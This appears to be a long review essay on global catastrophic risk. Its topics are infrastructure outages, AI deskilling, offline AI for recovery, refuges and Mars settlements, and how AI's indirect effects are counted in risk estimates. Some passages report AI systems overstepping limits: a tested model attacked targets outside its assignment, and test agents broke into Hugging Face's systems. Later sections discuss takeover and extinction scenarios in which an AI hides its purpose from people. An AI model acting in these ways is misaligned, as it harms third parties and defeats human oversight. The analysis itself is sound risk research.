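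After the March attack, AWS advised customers in Bahrain to move to other data centres, and most did so before a second zone failed in April, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that some of those who stayed lost data permanently. The customers who moved had some weeks to do it and working data centres available abroad, but in a worldwide disaster customers might have neither.

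### Ten suppliers and one data-centre region

Suppose ten suppliers each fail in 1% of crises. If their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail in a given crisis is 0.01^10, or 10^−20. If all ten use the same data-centre region and fail when, and only when, it does, the probability is 1%.

Suppose each of ten suppliers has a 1% chance of failing in a crisis. An average of 0.1 suppliers fail per crisis, whether they fail independently or all depend on the same region. At least one supplier fails in 9.6% of crises if they are independent, compared with 1% if they share a region. But when the shared region fails, all ten fail together and no supplier is left to take over. Suppliers that share a region could therefore provide years of reliable service while remaining at risk of failing all at once.

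Real suppliers are never fully independent. If one crisis in 1,000 cut off power everywhere, all ten would fail together in at least 0.1% of crises, however far apart their data centres were. Suppliers can also share an AI model, and a faulty update or a successful attack on that model could affect all of them.

Customers may not know that they depend on the same infrastructure. During the October 2025 outage, some users of an AWS data-analysis service were locked out for about an hour and a half in every region of the world because a defect made their logins depend on systems in Virginia.

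### Skill loss among endoscopists

Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared how well doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas without AI before and after the centres introduced it.

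Zhou (2025) summarizes the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

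The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The two groups of patients differed, and the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The result is more convincing because the later group included more men, who have more adenomas. But the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the doctors may mostly have missed less dangerous growths.

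A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm wide.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
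|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The differences between the first and last columns could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI for other patients, and that the effect fades once AI is gone. If so, doctors would perform worst just after a sudden outage, then recover with practice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, treats the Polish result as a signal that needs confirmation.

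Neither study covers the more serious possibility, that people never learn a skill because AI has always done the work. An experienced doctor can regain a habit in weeks, but training a new doctor takes years, and the people able to teach may have retired.

### AI as a cause of outages

AI can also cause outages by helping attackers. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, in a simulation. The Next Web reported that month that the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs by tampering with software they relied on, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. An attack of this kind could spread much as CrowdStrike's faulty update did.

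In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part.

Ordinary attackers can already disrupt food supplies. In October 2026, cyberattacks reportedly affected refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets and spoiled food, according to Business Standard's *Cyberattacks, tech outages in 2026*. The article mentions no role for AI. Defenders can use the same AI capabilities as attackers to find and fix weaknesses, but a supermarket may take much longer to update its freezers than an attacker takes to find a fault.

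### The case that AI makes society more resilient

When equipment fails, software can often route traffic around it in seconds. AWS relies on automation to maintain hundreds of thousands of address records and to work around broken hardware. Most of these repairs go unnoticed, so a list of famous outages makes automation look worse than it is. AI could also search records for the cause of a failure and suggest repairs. But AWS's engineers found the cause of the 2025 outage in 50 minutes, and most of the delay came from restarting systems safely afterwards. An AI repair system that ran on the failed network could also be unavailable.

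AI may help most when people are scarce. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that Sánchez reviews, AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%, and doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. During a pandemic, with many doctors ill, similar cuts in workload could keep a hospital running.

A review of 44 randomized trials, cited by Zhou, found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without, a gain of 8 points. If loss of skill lowers detection by 6 points whenever AI is unavailable, AI still raises the average detection rate unless it is unavailable more than 57% of the time. The gain and the loss come from different groups of doctors, so the calculation is only an illustration.

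This is a strong argument for using AI in ordinary medicine, but a weaker one when considering catastrophic risk, because the benefits come mostly in normal times and the losses could all come in the same crisis. A hospital can keep most of the benefits and limit the losses by having staff practise regularly without AI.

### From hours to years

Short outages reveal hidden connections and show whether backups work. They are much weaker evidence of what a loss lasting years would do, because stocks and outside help cover the first few days. Data-centre batteries last only until generators start, and the generators soon need more fuel. Hospitals can postpone operations for a day with little harm, but not for a year. In every case in the table at the start of this section, engineers elsewhere still had power, working computers and spare parts.

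The harm per day could therefore rise steeply as stocks ran out, or fall as people returned to paper records, called back retired workers and rationed what they had. A 14-hour outage is too short to show which effect would be stronger.

Longer outages are rare, and other events make them hard to interpret. Iran's internet traffic fell below 1% of its earlier level on 28 February 2026, during the war, and the shutdown was still largely in place in late April, according to Belson's *閉鎖、停電、紛争*, the Japanese edition of a review by the internet company Cloudflare. The country didn't collapse, but the government had ordered the shutdown and let selected users reach approved sites. Researchers also can't easily separate the shutdown's harm from the war's.

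A solar storm could cause a much longer outage by damaging large power transformers, which can take two years or more to replace. Even then, losing AI alone would be unlikely to end civilization today, because nearly all essential services ran without it a few years ago and many of the people who ran them are still working. That protection will weaken as they retire, unless their successors learn to do the work without AI and organizations keep the equipment and records needed for it.

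## Feasibility of AI-assisted recovery, refuges and off-world settlements

AI might help survivors of a catastrophe rebuild, and help run shelters or off-world settlements where people could live through it. Nobody has tested this at the scale needed, so the evidence consists of engineering estimates and small analogues such as submarines and polar stations.

Recovery may be likely even without AI. GiveWell (2015), an American charity evaluator, published a very uncertain guess that civilization would be significantly more likely than not to recover fully from a global catastrophe. If so, AI would matter only where recovery would otherwise fail.

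### A language model on a solar panel

Without an internet connection, a language model stored on a laptop could suggest what is causing a fever, when to plant a crop or how to repair a pump, and it could translate a foreign manual. A model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up about 4 gigabytes if each parameter uses four bits, and an ordinary laptop can run it.

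A language model that can run on a laptop needs little power. With the equivalent of four hours of full sunshine a day, a 100-watt solar panel produces 400 watt-hours, and perhaps 300 remain after losses in the battery and wiring. A laptop drawing 50 watts could run for six hours on that. If the model wrote seven words a second, it could give about 380 answers of 400 words each. A 10-kilowatt server for the largest models would need 200 such panels to run for the same six hours.

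These figures assume normal sunlight. If smoke from a nuclear war or haze from a huge eruption blocked 90% of it, the laptop could run for 36 minutes a day, enough for about 38 answers.

Hardware would be a bigger problem than power. Flash drives store data as electric charge, which slowly leaks away. The industry standard requires a worn consumer drive to keep its data for only a year without power, although a lightly used one usually lasts longer. Chips can work for decades, but batteries, fans and other parts tend to fail sooner. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (Salotti, 2020) gives a typical lifetime of about ten years for computers, robots and vehicles. If each laptop had a 10% chance of failing every year, about 12 out of 100 would still work after 20 years and probably none after 50. Sealed spares would make the supply last longer.

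Survivors could not make new advanced chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print them, and each machine contains about 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. The science fiction writer Charles Stross guessed in 2010 that maintaining today's technology takes at least 100 million people, and his upper bound, given in *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?*, was about a billion. In a passage quoted in Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, he points out that even a specialism with only 500 experts has to train about 20 new ones a year. *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation …* estimates about 600 million by adding the foreign workers who supply the United States to the country's own population.

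AI could lower these numbers by replacing some of the experts and teachers. But chip-making is one of the industries that need the most specialists, so a small population could not keep its AI running indefinitely. Survivors would probably have a decade or two to learn what they could from it and write down the answers.

### How good the advice would be

*GPT-4 as an Agronomist Assistant?* (Silva et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 answered 93% of the questions correctly on exams that agronomists take to renew their certification. But a farmer depends on many decisions in a row. If a harvest required ten independent pieces of advice, all ten would be right only 48% of the time at that accuracy. GPT-4 was also far too large to run on a laptop, though small models have improved a great deal since 2023.

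The gap between how well a model performs alone and how well people perform with its help is wider for medical advice. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems. Language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5%, no better than people who used other sources of their choice. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. Frightened survivors with no doctor to consult might do worse.

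The laboratory trial with 153 beginners is a similar reason for caution about manual work, since access to language models didn't significantly raise the share who completed the core tasks. There seems to be no comparable trial in which people farm or repair machines with only an offline model to help them. Such a trial would be cheap and safe compared with most research on existential risk.

Printed manuals, by contrast, need no electricity, last for centuries on good paper, and their text doesn't change between readings. *Where There Is No Doctor*, a health manual for villages without a clinic, already covers many of the problems survivors would have. But a book can't ask a follow-up question or adapt its instructions to the materials at hand. A sensible store of knowledge would therefore include both trusted manuals and an AI model to help people find and understand passages in them.

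Several projects store knowledge for offline use or the distant future. Kiwix lets people download all of Wikipedia and read it without an internet connection. In 2020 GitHub, a company that hosts software, put 21 terabytes of public code on film in a former Arctic coal mine. The archive is designed to last 1,000 years, but neither it nor Kiwix supplies working computers.

It is also unclear how much skill written records preserve. In the online discussion *The Tasmania Effect* (2010), one reader argues that people with access to the records could relearn any skill they needed. Another notes that many participants in a related debate thought technical documents would not be enough without living experts to explain the subtleties. A language model falls somewhere between a document and a living expert, because it can explain a document in many ways but can't feel whether a weld is sound.

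### The case for refuges

A refuge is a place where a group of people could survive a catastrophe and then help to rebuild. *Existential Risks* (Jebari, 2014) proposes underground refuges that are always occupied. Existing bunkers stay mostly empty until an alarm, when someone already infected with a slow-acting engineered virus could carry it inside.

Each refuge would hold about 150 people of child-bearing age, roughly the number with whom one person can maintain stable relationships. Governments would choose them by lot, as for jury service, quarantine them for a few weeks and replace them every year or so. They would have decades of supplies, indoor farms, fish tanks, a small nuclear reactor, manuals and databases. Jebari estimates the cost by comparison with an American Ohio-class submarine, which carries 155 people and costs $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, a refuge would be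 far cheaper than a Moon colony for 80 people, which he estimates would cost $700 billion plus $150 billion a year.

He borrows the idea from engineering, where designers add barriers that work even when the cause of a failure is unforeseen. A refuge could likewise protect against dangers that nobody has thought of.

*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) sets a stricter standard called surface independence. The refuge would be underground, underwater or in space, completely cut off from the Earth's surface. This would protect its residents from the disaster and from desperate people outside, but an underground refuge would overheat unless pipes carried its waste heat into rock, groundwater or ice. Chemical synthesis could make food with less energy than indoor farming, though people might not enjoy eating it.

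### Beckstead's doubts

In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) argues that a refuge makes a decisive difference only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can help civilization recover when nobody outside could do so without them. He goes through the proposed catastrophes and finds few that meet these conditions.

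Some catastrophes would kill everyone, including the people in a refuge. Others, such as earthquakes, would leave plenty of survivors elsewhere. Climate change and nearby stellar explosions would damage the environment for longer than people could stay in a refuge. Beckstead finds only two cases in which the people inside might plausibly be the sole survivors: a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, and a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon built to spread long-lasting radiation. He considers the bomb very unlikely to work. To leave no survivors outside the refuge, a pandemic would have to reach more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples, as well as submarine crews who can stay underwater for over 90 days.

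A food crisis or social collapse would leave many survivors. Even if only one person in 10,000 lived, there would be about 800,000 people, so a refuge of 150 would add almost nothing to the total supply of food or skills. But its residents would be isolated, organized and well supplied in one place, while everyone else would be scattered. Beckstead thinks this advantage is the most promising argument for refuges, but expects more from biosecurity, nuclear security and plans to scale up food production quickly.

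Jebari's strongest point is about unforeseen dangers. Beckstead replies that unknown catastrophes, like the known ones, would probably destroy too much or too little for a refuge to matter. That is a reasonable default, but it is only partly convincing because the dangers people have imagined are a poor sample of those they haven't. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* describes converted nuclear submarines as one of the most cost-effective options, and an inexpensive refuge could be worth building even if it had only a small chance of being decisive.

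### What automation would change

Small isolated communities already exist, but nearly all of them depend on the outside world. About 40 people spend each winter at the South Pole, where planes can't normally reach them for around eight months. They live on food and fuel that arrived in summer. Submarine crews make their own air and water but return to port for food and repairs.

Automation can reduce the number of people needed to run a refuge. The Soviet Union's Alfa-class submarines had crews of about 30, a fraction of the usual number, because they were highly automated. But the crews relied heavily on bases for maintenance, and the reactors needed special equipment on shore. A refuge would have no such outside support, so it would need people or robots that could repair everything, including the robots, for decades.

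Biosphere 2 in Arizona is the best-known attempt to do without outside supplies. Eight people lived inside the sealed complex from 1991 to 1993. They grew about four-fifths of their food and lost a good deal of weight. Oxygen fell from 21% to about 14% of the air because microbes in the rich soil used it up and the concrete absorbed much of the carbon dioxide the microbes gave off. Managers eventually pumped in oxygen. Jebari also notes reports of depression and rival factions among the crew.

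AI might have worked out sooner where the missing oxygen was going, and robots could have done some of the farm work, but neither could have produced more oxygen without spare equipment and power. A smaller crew would also need less food, but a crew meant to repopulate the Earth can't be very small. Jebari suggests storing frozen embryos to increase genetic variety, although some residents would still have to bear and raise the children.

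### How many people a settlement needs

Published estimates of a settlement's minimum population differ greatly because researchers have asked different questions. Salotti treats the engineering most explicitly. In his model, a Martian settlement survives if the work it needs takes less time than its people have. An activity that would take one person alone *r* hours per Martian year takes each of *n* settlers *r*/*n*^*α* hours. A higher *α* means the work is easier to share. For oxygen production, *r* is 380 and *α* is 0.7, so each of 100 settlers would spend about 15 hours on it per Martian year. Farming is harder to share, with an *r* of 940 and an *α* of 0.3, so each of the 100 would spend about 236 hours on it.

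Salotti adds up the time needed for dozens of activities and concludes that 110 people would be enough. His published inputs don't quite reproduce that figure. He assumes that people can work for 31.25% of the year, which gives a minimum of about 250 people when applied to his tables. The 31.25% looks like a slip, because it is three-quarters of the time people spend sleeping, eating and washing, not three-quarters of the time left over. The latter would be 43.75%, which gives about 93 people. Salotti also estimated the hours himself and calls the result rough, so the model supports a figure between several dozen and a few hundred.

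Based on the same tables, the corrected minimum would fall from 93 people to about 35 if robots halved the hours for everything except social activities such as child care and health care. Genetics would then become the tighter limit. Live Science's *Just 22 people are needed to colonize Mars* mentions a 2018 calculation that a voyage lasting many generations would need at least 98 people to remain genetically healthy. However, Salotti assumes that settlers could survive without computers or robots, and leaves open whether such machines would save more time than people spent making and maintaining them.

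The figure of 22 in Live Science's headline comes from *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (Arguello, Hammer and colleagues, 2023), which simulates settlers with four personality types who cope differently with stress. The colony starts fully built, with a nuclear generator, and can receive food from Earth every 78 weeks. Salotti told Live Science that the personality types were oversimplified, and that an autonomous colony needs a wider range of skills and a larger gene pool.

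Other estimates are much higher. *Mars Colonization* cites the astronomer Chris Impey's estimate that a colony needs at least 5,000 people to last. Smithsonian magazine's *A Million People on Mars May Not Be Wishful Thinking* describes a study, mainly about food, in which Cannon and Britt calculated that a million people on Mars could be self-sufficient within a century.

| Source of estimate | People | What they could do |
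|---|---|---|
| Arguello and colleagues | 22 | Run a finished colony with supplies from Earth |
| 2018 genetic study | 98 | Avoid dangerous inbreeding over many generations |
| Salotti | 110 | Survive on Mars with simple technology and no help |
| Impey | 5,000 | Keep a colony going in the long term |
| Cannon and Britt | 1,000,000 | Feed themselves on Mars |
| Stross | 100 million to 1 billion | Maintain today's technology |

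A settlement protects against existential risk only if it can survive after shipments from Earth stop. Salotti's 110 settlers would do this by avoiding LEDs, complex chemistry and most modern industry. They would still have to make solar cells and spacesuits, which Salotti accepts would be difficult without modern tools. Salotti assumes that there is a way to make spacesuits from local materials. Nobody has shown how a few hundred people could do that, let alone make medicines or chips.

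### Construction on the Moon and Mars by 2026

Plans for settlement have moved much faster than construction. In February 2026 Elon Musk said SpaceX would prioritize a "self-growing city" on the Moon over a city on Mars, and thought it could be built in less than ten years. The Independent's *Elon Musk shifts focus to ‘self-growing city’ on the moon* adds that he has often missed his own deadlines. NDTV's *Moon Before Mars?* reports that the plan relies on robots that would build with little human help. SpaceX was then aiming for its first uncrewed lunar landing in March 2027.

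By July, Musk was hoping to have tens of thousands of people on the Moon within ten years, a number he admitted was outrageous given that only about a dozen had ever been there (Folk, 2026, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*). In August he told investors about plans for satellite factories on the Moon (Kovac, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*). The US government has the more limited goal of establishing the first parts of a permanent outpost by 2030.

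No robot has yet built a habitat on another world. In the most relevant achievement so far, a small device on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from the Martian atmosphere between 2021 and 2023, enough for one person to breathe for about three and a half hours. In Texas, a company used a large 3D printer to build a practice Mars habitat for NASA, with people supervising and finishing the work. *Agent Mars* (2026) simulates a Mars base in which 93 software agents represent crew members and equipment. Researchers can use it to compare ways of organizing decisions, but it doesn't test whether machines can do physical work on Mars, such as digging a trench.

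Independence from Earth would take much longer than a first landing. Salotti expects settlers to need centuries to develop a modern society step by step. Superintelligent AI directing capable robots might greatly shorten this, but humanity would then have faced much of the danger from AI before the settlement was ready.

### Which dangers a refuge or settlement covers

The table compares an underground refuge that always has people inside with a settlement that no longer needs Earth. Nobody has built either.

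| Danger | Underground refuge | Independent settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Good protection if nobody inside is infected | Good protection if arrivals stop in time |
| Nuclear war | Protects against fallout and hunger, but many others would probably survive | Good protection unless the war spreads into space |
| Asteroid or supervolcano | Useful if supplies outlast the darkness | Good protection |
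| Extreme climate change | Little help, because the damage lasts too long | Some protection |
| Permanent tyranny | Little help, since a government would probably run it | Depends on whether the regime controls the settlement |
| Hostile superintelligence | Very little | Very little |

The case for refuges is strongest for pandemics. Ord estimates the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. If refuges removed a tenth of that, total risk would fall by 1 in 300, over 30 times the reduction from eliminating every natural risk. Beckstead's objection applies here, because remote peoples and submarine crews already provide part of that protection.

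Covid-19 also showed that a whole country or region can serve as a pandemic refuge. Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) summarizes a study by Baum and Adams, who found that China and Western Australia worked as refuges during the first two years of the pandemic. Neither kept the virus out permanently. Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Pandemic Refuges* notes that while the study was under review, China struggled with the Omicron variant and Western Australia decided to open its borders. A large region has farms, hospitals and factories that a bunker lacks, but it is much harder to seal.

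Beckstead lists runaway AI among the catastrophes that would destroy a refuge too. A hostile superintelligence could search construction records and satellite images for a hidden bunker, and would have years to reach a refuge on Mars. Distance might help against a weaker system that couldn't build its own rockets. Even then, a settlement that ran on AI from Earth could already contain the hostile system.

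An AI that controlled a refuge's air, reactor and doors could also malfunction without being hostile. Refuges that shared a model could all fail in the same crisis, when nobody outside could send a fix. Jebari suggests that the doors might lock automatically after a signal of global disaster, such as a collapse in share prices, to stop residents from rushing out. A false signal could trap them, and he offers a majority vote as an alternative. Refuges could reduce the danger by using different systems from one another and keeping hand-operated valves and switches.

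## How AI's indirect effects are counted in estimates of total risk

If AI helped start a nuclear war that ended civilization, a researcher could record it as a nuclear catastrophe, an AI catastrophe or both. Researchers choose differently and often don't state their choice. Two people who agree about what is likely to happen can therefore publish very different figures for the risk from AI.

### Three ways to count

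The simplest method assigns each catastrophe to its direct cause, such as warheads, a pathogen or an AI system that has seized control. Every catastrophe belongs to one category, so the categories add up to the total. A nuclear war that began because an AI system misread radar data counts toward nuclear risk.

Another method counts a catastrophe towards AI's share of the risk if it would not have happened without AI, whatever weapon did the damage. Removing either AI or nuclear weapons would have prevented the war in the last paragraph, so it counts in full towards both shares. The shares can therefore add up to more than the total risk.

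AI's net effect is the difference between total risk with AI and total risk without it. This is the only measure that includes the catastrophes AI prevents.

An invented example shows how far the results can differ. It assumes that at most one existential catastrophe can happen in the century.

| Catastrophe | Risk with AI | Part that needs AI | Risk without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 3% | 3 points | 0% |
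| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.4 points | 0.6% |
| Pandemic | 2% | 1.0 points | 1.0% |
| Wars and pandemics that AI prevents | 0% | – | 0.8% |
| Total | 6% | 4.4 points | 2.4% |

AI's share of the risk is 3% by direct cause and 4.4% by the second count, which also includes the 1.4 points that AI adds to the other risks. The shares for nuclear weapons and pathogens stay at 1% and 2%, so those 1.4 points are counted twice and the three shares add up to 7.4%, more than the total risk of 6%. Total risk would be 2.4% without AI, so AI's net effect is +3.6 points. Excluding AI takeover, the net effect is +0.6 points, because AI adds 1.4 points to the other risks and prevents 0.8.

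If AI prevented 2 points of risk instead of 0.8, its net effect on the other risks would be −0.6 points, but AI's share would still be 3% by direct cause and 4.4% by the second count. So we can't tell from either share whether AI makes the other catastrophes more or less likely.

### How Ord and others handle the overlap

Ord's table of existential risks mostly counts risks by their direct cause. Great-power war is a large risk factor, but it has no row because it would do its damage through weapons that have their own rows. The rows add up to about 19%, but Ord's total is 1 in 6, or about 17%. If the risks were independent, the total would be about 18%, because adding the rows double-counts cases where more than one catastrophe happens in the same century. Rounding could explain the remaining difference.

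Ord has also given a figure for climate change that is closer to a net effect. Aird quotes an interview in which Ord guessed that existential risk would fall by 0.1 to 1 percentage points if climate change stopped being an issue, partly because international tension would ease. Ord puts the risk from climate change as a direct cause at only 0.1%. Aird notes that Ord might have meant 0.1–1% of the total risk, which would be a much smaller fall, but thinks this unlikely because Ord called climate change a bigger danger as a risk factor than as a direct cause.

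Ord's table has no such figure for AI. Its AI row covers only unaligned systems, so it leaves out cases where an AI works as a government intends and helps it start a war. James Fodor's estimate of 0.05% for the same risk, also in Aird's database, is narrower still because it covers a single route to catastrophe and excludes both misuse and competition between powerful AI systems.

According to Techopedia, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a 46% probability that humanity will irreversibly damage its future within a decade of building powerful AI. AI takeover accounts for 22 points of this, additional extinction risk for 9, and other failures during a period of unusually fast technological change for the remaining 15. Quoting 46% as the risk of AI takeover would therefore more than double his estimate, while the 22% figure leaves out most of the indirect effects.

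### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Clancy took his forecasts of engineered pandemics from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also covered AI, nuclear war and natural hazards. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams whose members tried to persuade one another and wrote down their main arguments.

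Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so for dates after 2030, the Institute rewarded participants who correctly predicted the others' answers. It asked about catastrophic pandemics in separate surveys without discussion, because written arguments might have given attackers ideas.

The table gives the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100, as Rose Hadshar reports them. Extinction here includes any event that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

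| Cause | More than 10% of people die within five years | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause (a separate question) | 9.05% | 1% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Specialists gave higher figures for both outcomes. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12% and of extinction from AI at 3%. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the median biosecurity expert put the chance of catastrophe from engineered pathogens at 3% and of extinction at 1%, but only seven such experts completed the final survey.

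For the AI question, forecasters estimated how likely AI was to "cause" extinction. In their written arguments, they mentioned nuclear weapons, biological weapons and attacks on supply chains as ways AI might do so, which suggests that some of them counted an AI-started nuclear war as AI risk. They could have counted the same war in their answer to the nuclear question. Other events might have been missed. Williams suggests that a pathogen released by an AI might fall outside the questions on biological weapons, which covered attacks by states and non-state actors.

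Protective effects are even harder to find in the answers. Some forecasters argued that AI might improve security as well as weaken it. If a forecaster lowered their nuclear forecast from 5% to 4% for that reason, it would look the same as a 4% forecast based on better diplomacy.

The superforecasters' figures for extinction from the five causes add up to 0.47%, less than half their separate figure of 1% for any cause. They may have been allowing for dangers that the tournament didn't ask about. The gap could also arise because the figures are medians, and the medians for each cause don't have to add up to the median for the total. Suppose three forecasters each see a 1% risk from a different cause and no risk from the other two. The median for every cause is zero, but the median total is 1%.

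### A follow-up question about AGI

In a survey after the tournament, the Institute asked participants to estimate the probability of human extinction by 2100, assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%. Hadshar compares this with 0.225%, their median for extinction caused by AI, and concludes that AGI would more than quadruple the risk.

That comparison is doubtful, because the follow-up question did not mention a cause. It is closer to the question about extinction from any cause, for which the superforecasters' median was also 1%. By that comparison, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070 does not change the median estimate of total extinction risk. The apparent effect of AGI therefore depends heavily on the baseline. Neither comparison is reliable, though, because respondents may still have been thinking only of AI when they answered, and not everyone in the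 tournament took the follow-up survey.

### How accurate the forecasters were

The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked the forecasts for the first 38 questions to resolve, out of the tournament's 172. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. Both groups also expected faster progress in climate technology than occurred. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists.

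Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, though the median of everyone's forecasts was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's. People who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those who did badly. The results are a reason to expect faster AI progress than the superforecasters did, but they don't show whose estimate of extinction risk is better.

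*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group substantially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. People who disagree this much about AI's direct effects are unlikely to agree about its smaller, indirect ones.

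### Loss of control and other routes

Few estimates give a separate figure for AI's indirect effects. One exception is *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry in an essay contest about AI risk. Assuming somebody develops AGI by 2070, it estimates a 5.7% chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe from loss of control over AI and a 6.0% chance of one from all other AI-related routes. The other routes include nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes worse while people still control it.

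The calculation starts with the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users gave a 38% chance that more than a tenth of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that, if this happened, an AI failure would be the cause. Multiplying the two gives about 17%. The essay divides this by 65%, an estimate of the chance of AGI by 2070, to get 26%.

It then divides the 26% among 16 scenarios, which differ in how intensely developers compete, how quickly AI improves, whether one system or several dominate, and whether the systems are aligned. For each scenario, it gives guesses of how often loss of control would be responsible and how often humanity would fail to recover.

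| Outcome | Loss of control | Other AI-related routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Recoverable | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

The nearly equal split between 5.7% and 6.0% depends on doubtful choices. The Metaculus question was about failures of AI, and Metaculus had a separate question for nuclear war. A war that AI made more likely may therefore not be counted in the 26%, yet the essay assigns nearly two-thirds of the 26% to indirect routes like this. It also counts every mixed case, such as a misaligned AI that misleads the public until a nuclear war breaks out, as loss of control.

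The chance of recovery matters just as much. The essay assumes that in every scenario, at least 20% of the catastrophes that don't involve loss of control are unrecoverable. Ord's equivalent figure for a full-scale nuclear war is 2%. Part of the difference may come from the definition, since the essay counts some disasters as unrecoverable if humanity has less than a 50% chance of returning to its earlier level within a thousand years.

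Even if its inputs were right, the essay would not give AI's net effect on risk, because it does not account for whether the same wars and pandemics would have happened without AI, or subtract those that AI prevents. It does make a reasonable case that funders who look only at loss of control could be missing a large part of AI risk.

### RAND's study of extinction

A team at RAND examined the most severe outcome, human extinction, more closely. Michael Vermeer, a scientist on the team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered three ways an AI might kill everyone and asked whether it could succeed, not whether it would try.

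| Means | What the RAND team concluded |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Firing all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads would probably leave survivors. It would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. |
| Pathogens | Extinction is plausible. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. |
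| Climate change | Carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. A few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. |

The team thinks none of these could happen by accident. An AI would need to aim to cause extinction, control the relevant weapons or factories, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after society collapsed.

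These findings matter here because most of AI's indirect effects involve no such intention. A false warning or a badly advised president could start a nuclear war, but according to RAND's analysis, that war would probably not kill everyone. The essay's floor of 20% would be very hard to defend if "unrecoverable" meant extinct. It is easier to defend if the word means a collapse from which civilization never recovers, an outcome the RAND team deliberately left out.

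### Can the risk be a few in a trillion?

Some writers put the extinction risk from nuclear war far lower than Ord or the superforecasters do. One calculation, published on an online forum, gives about 6 in a trillion a year. Over a century, that risk would be more than a million times smaller than Ord's 1 in 1,000, although his figure also includes permanent collapse.

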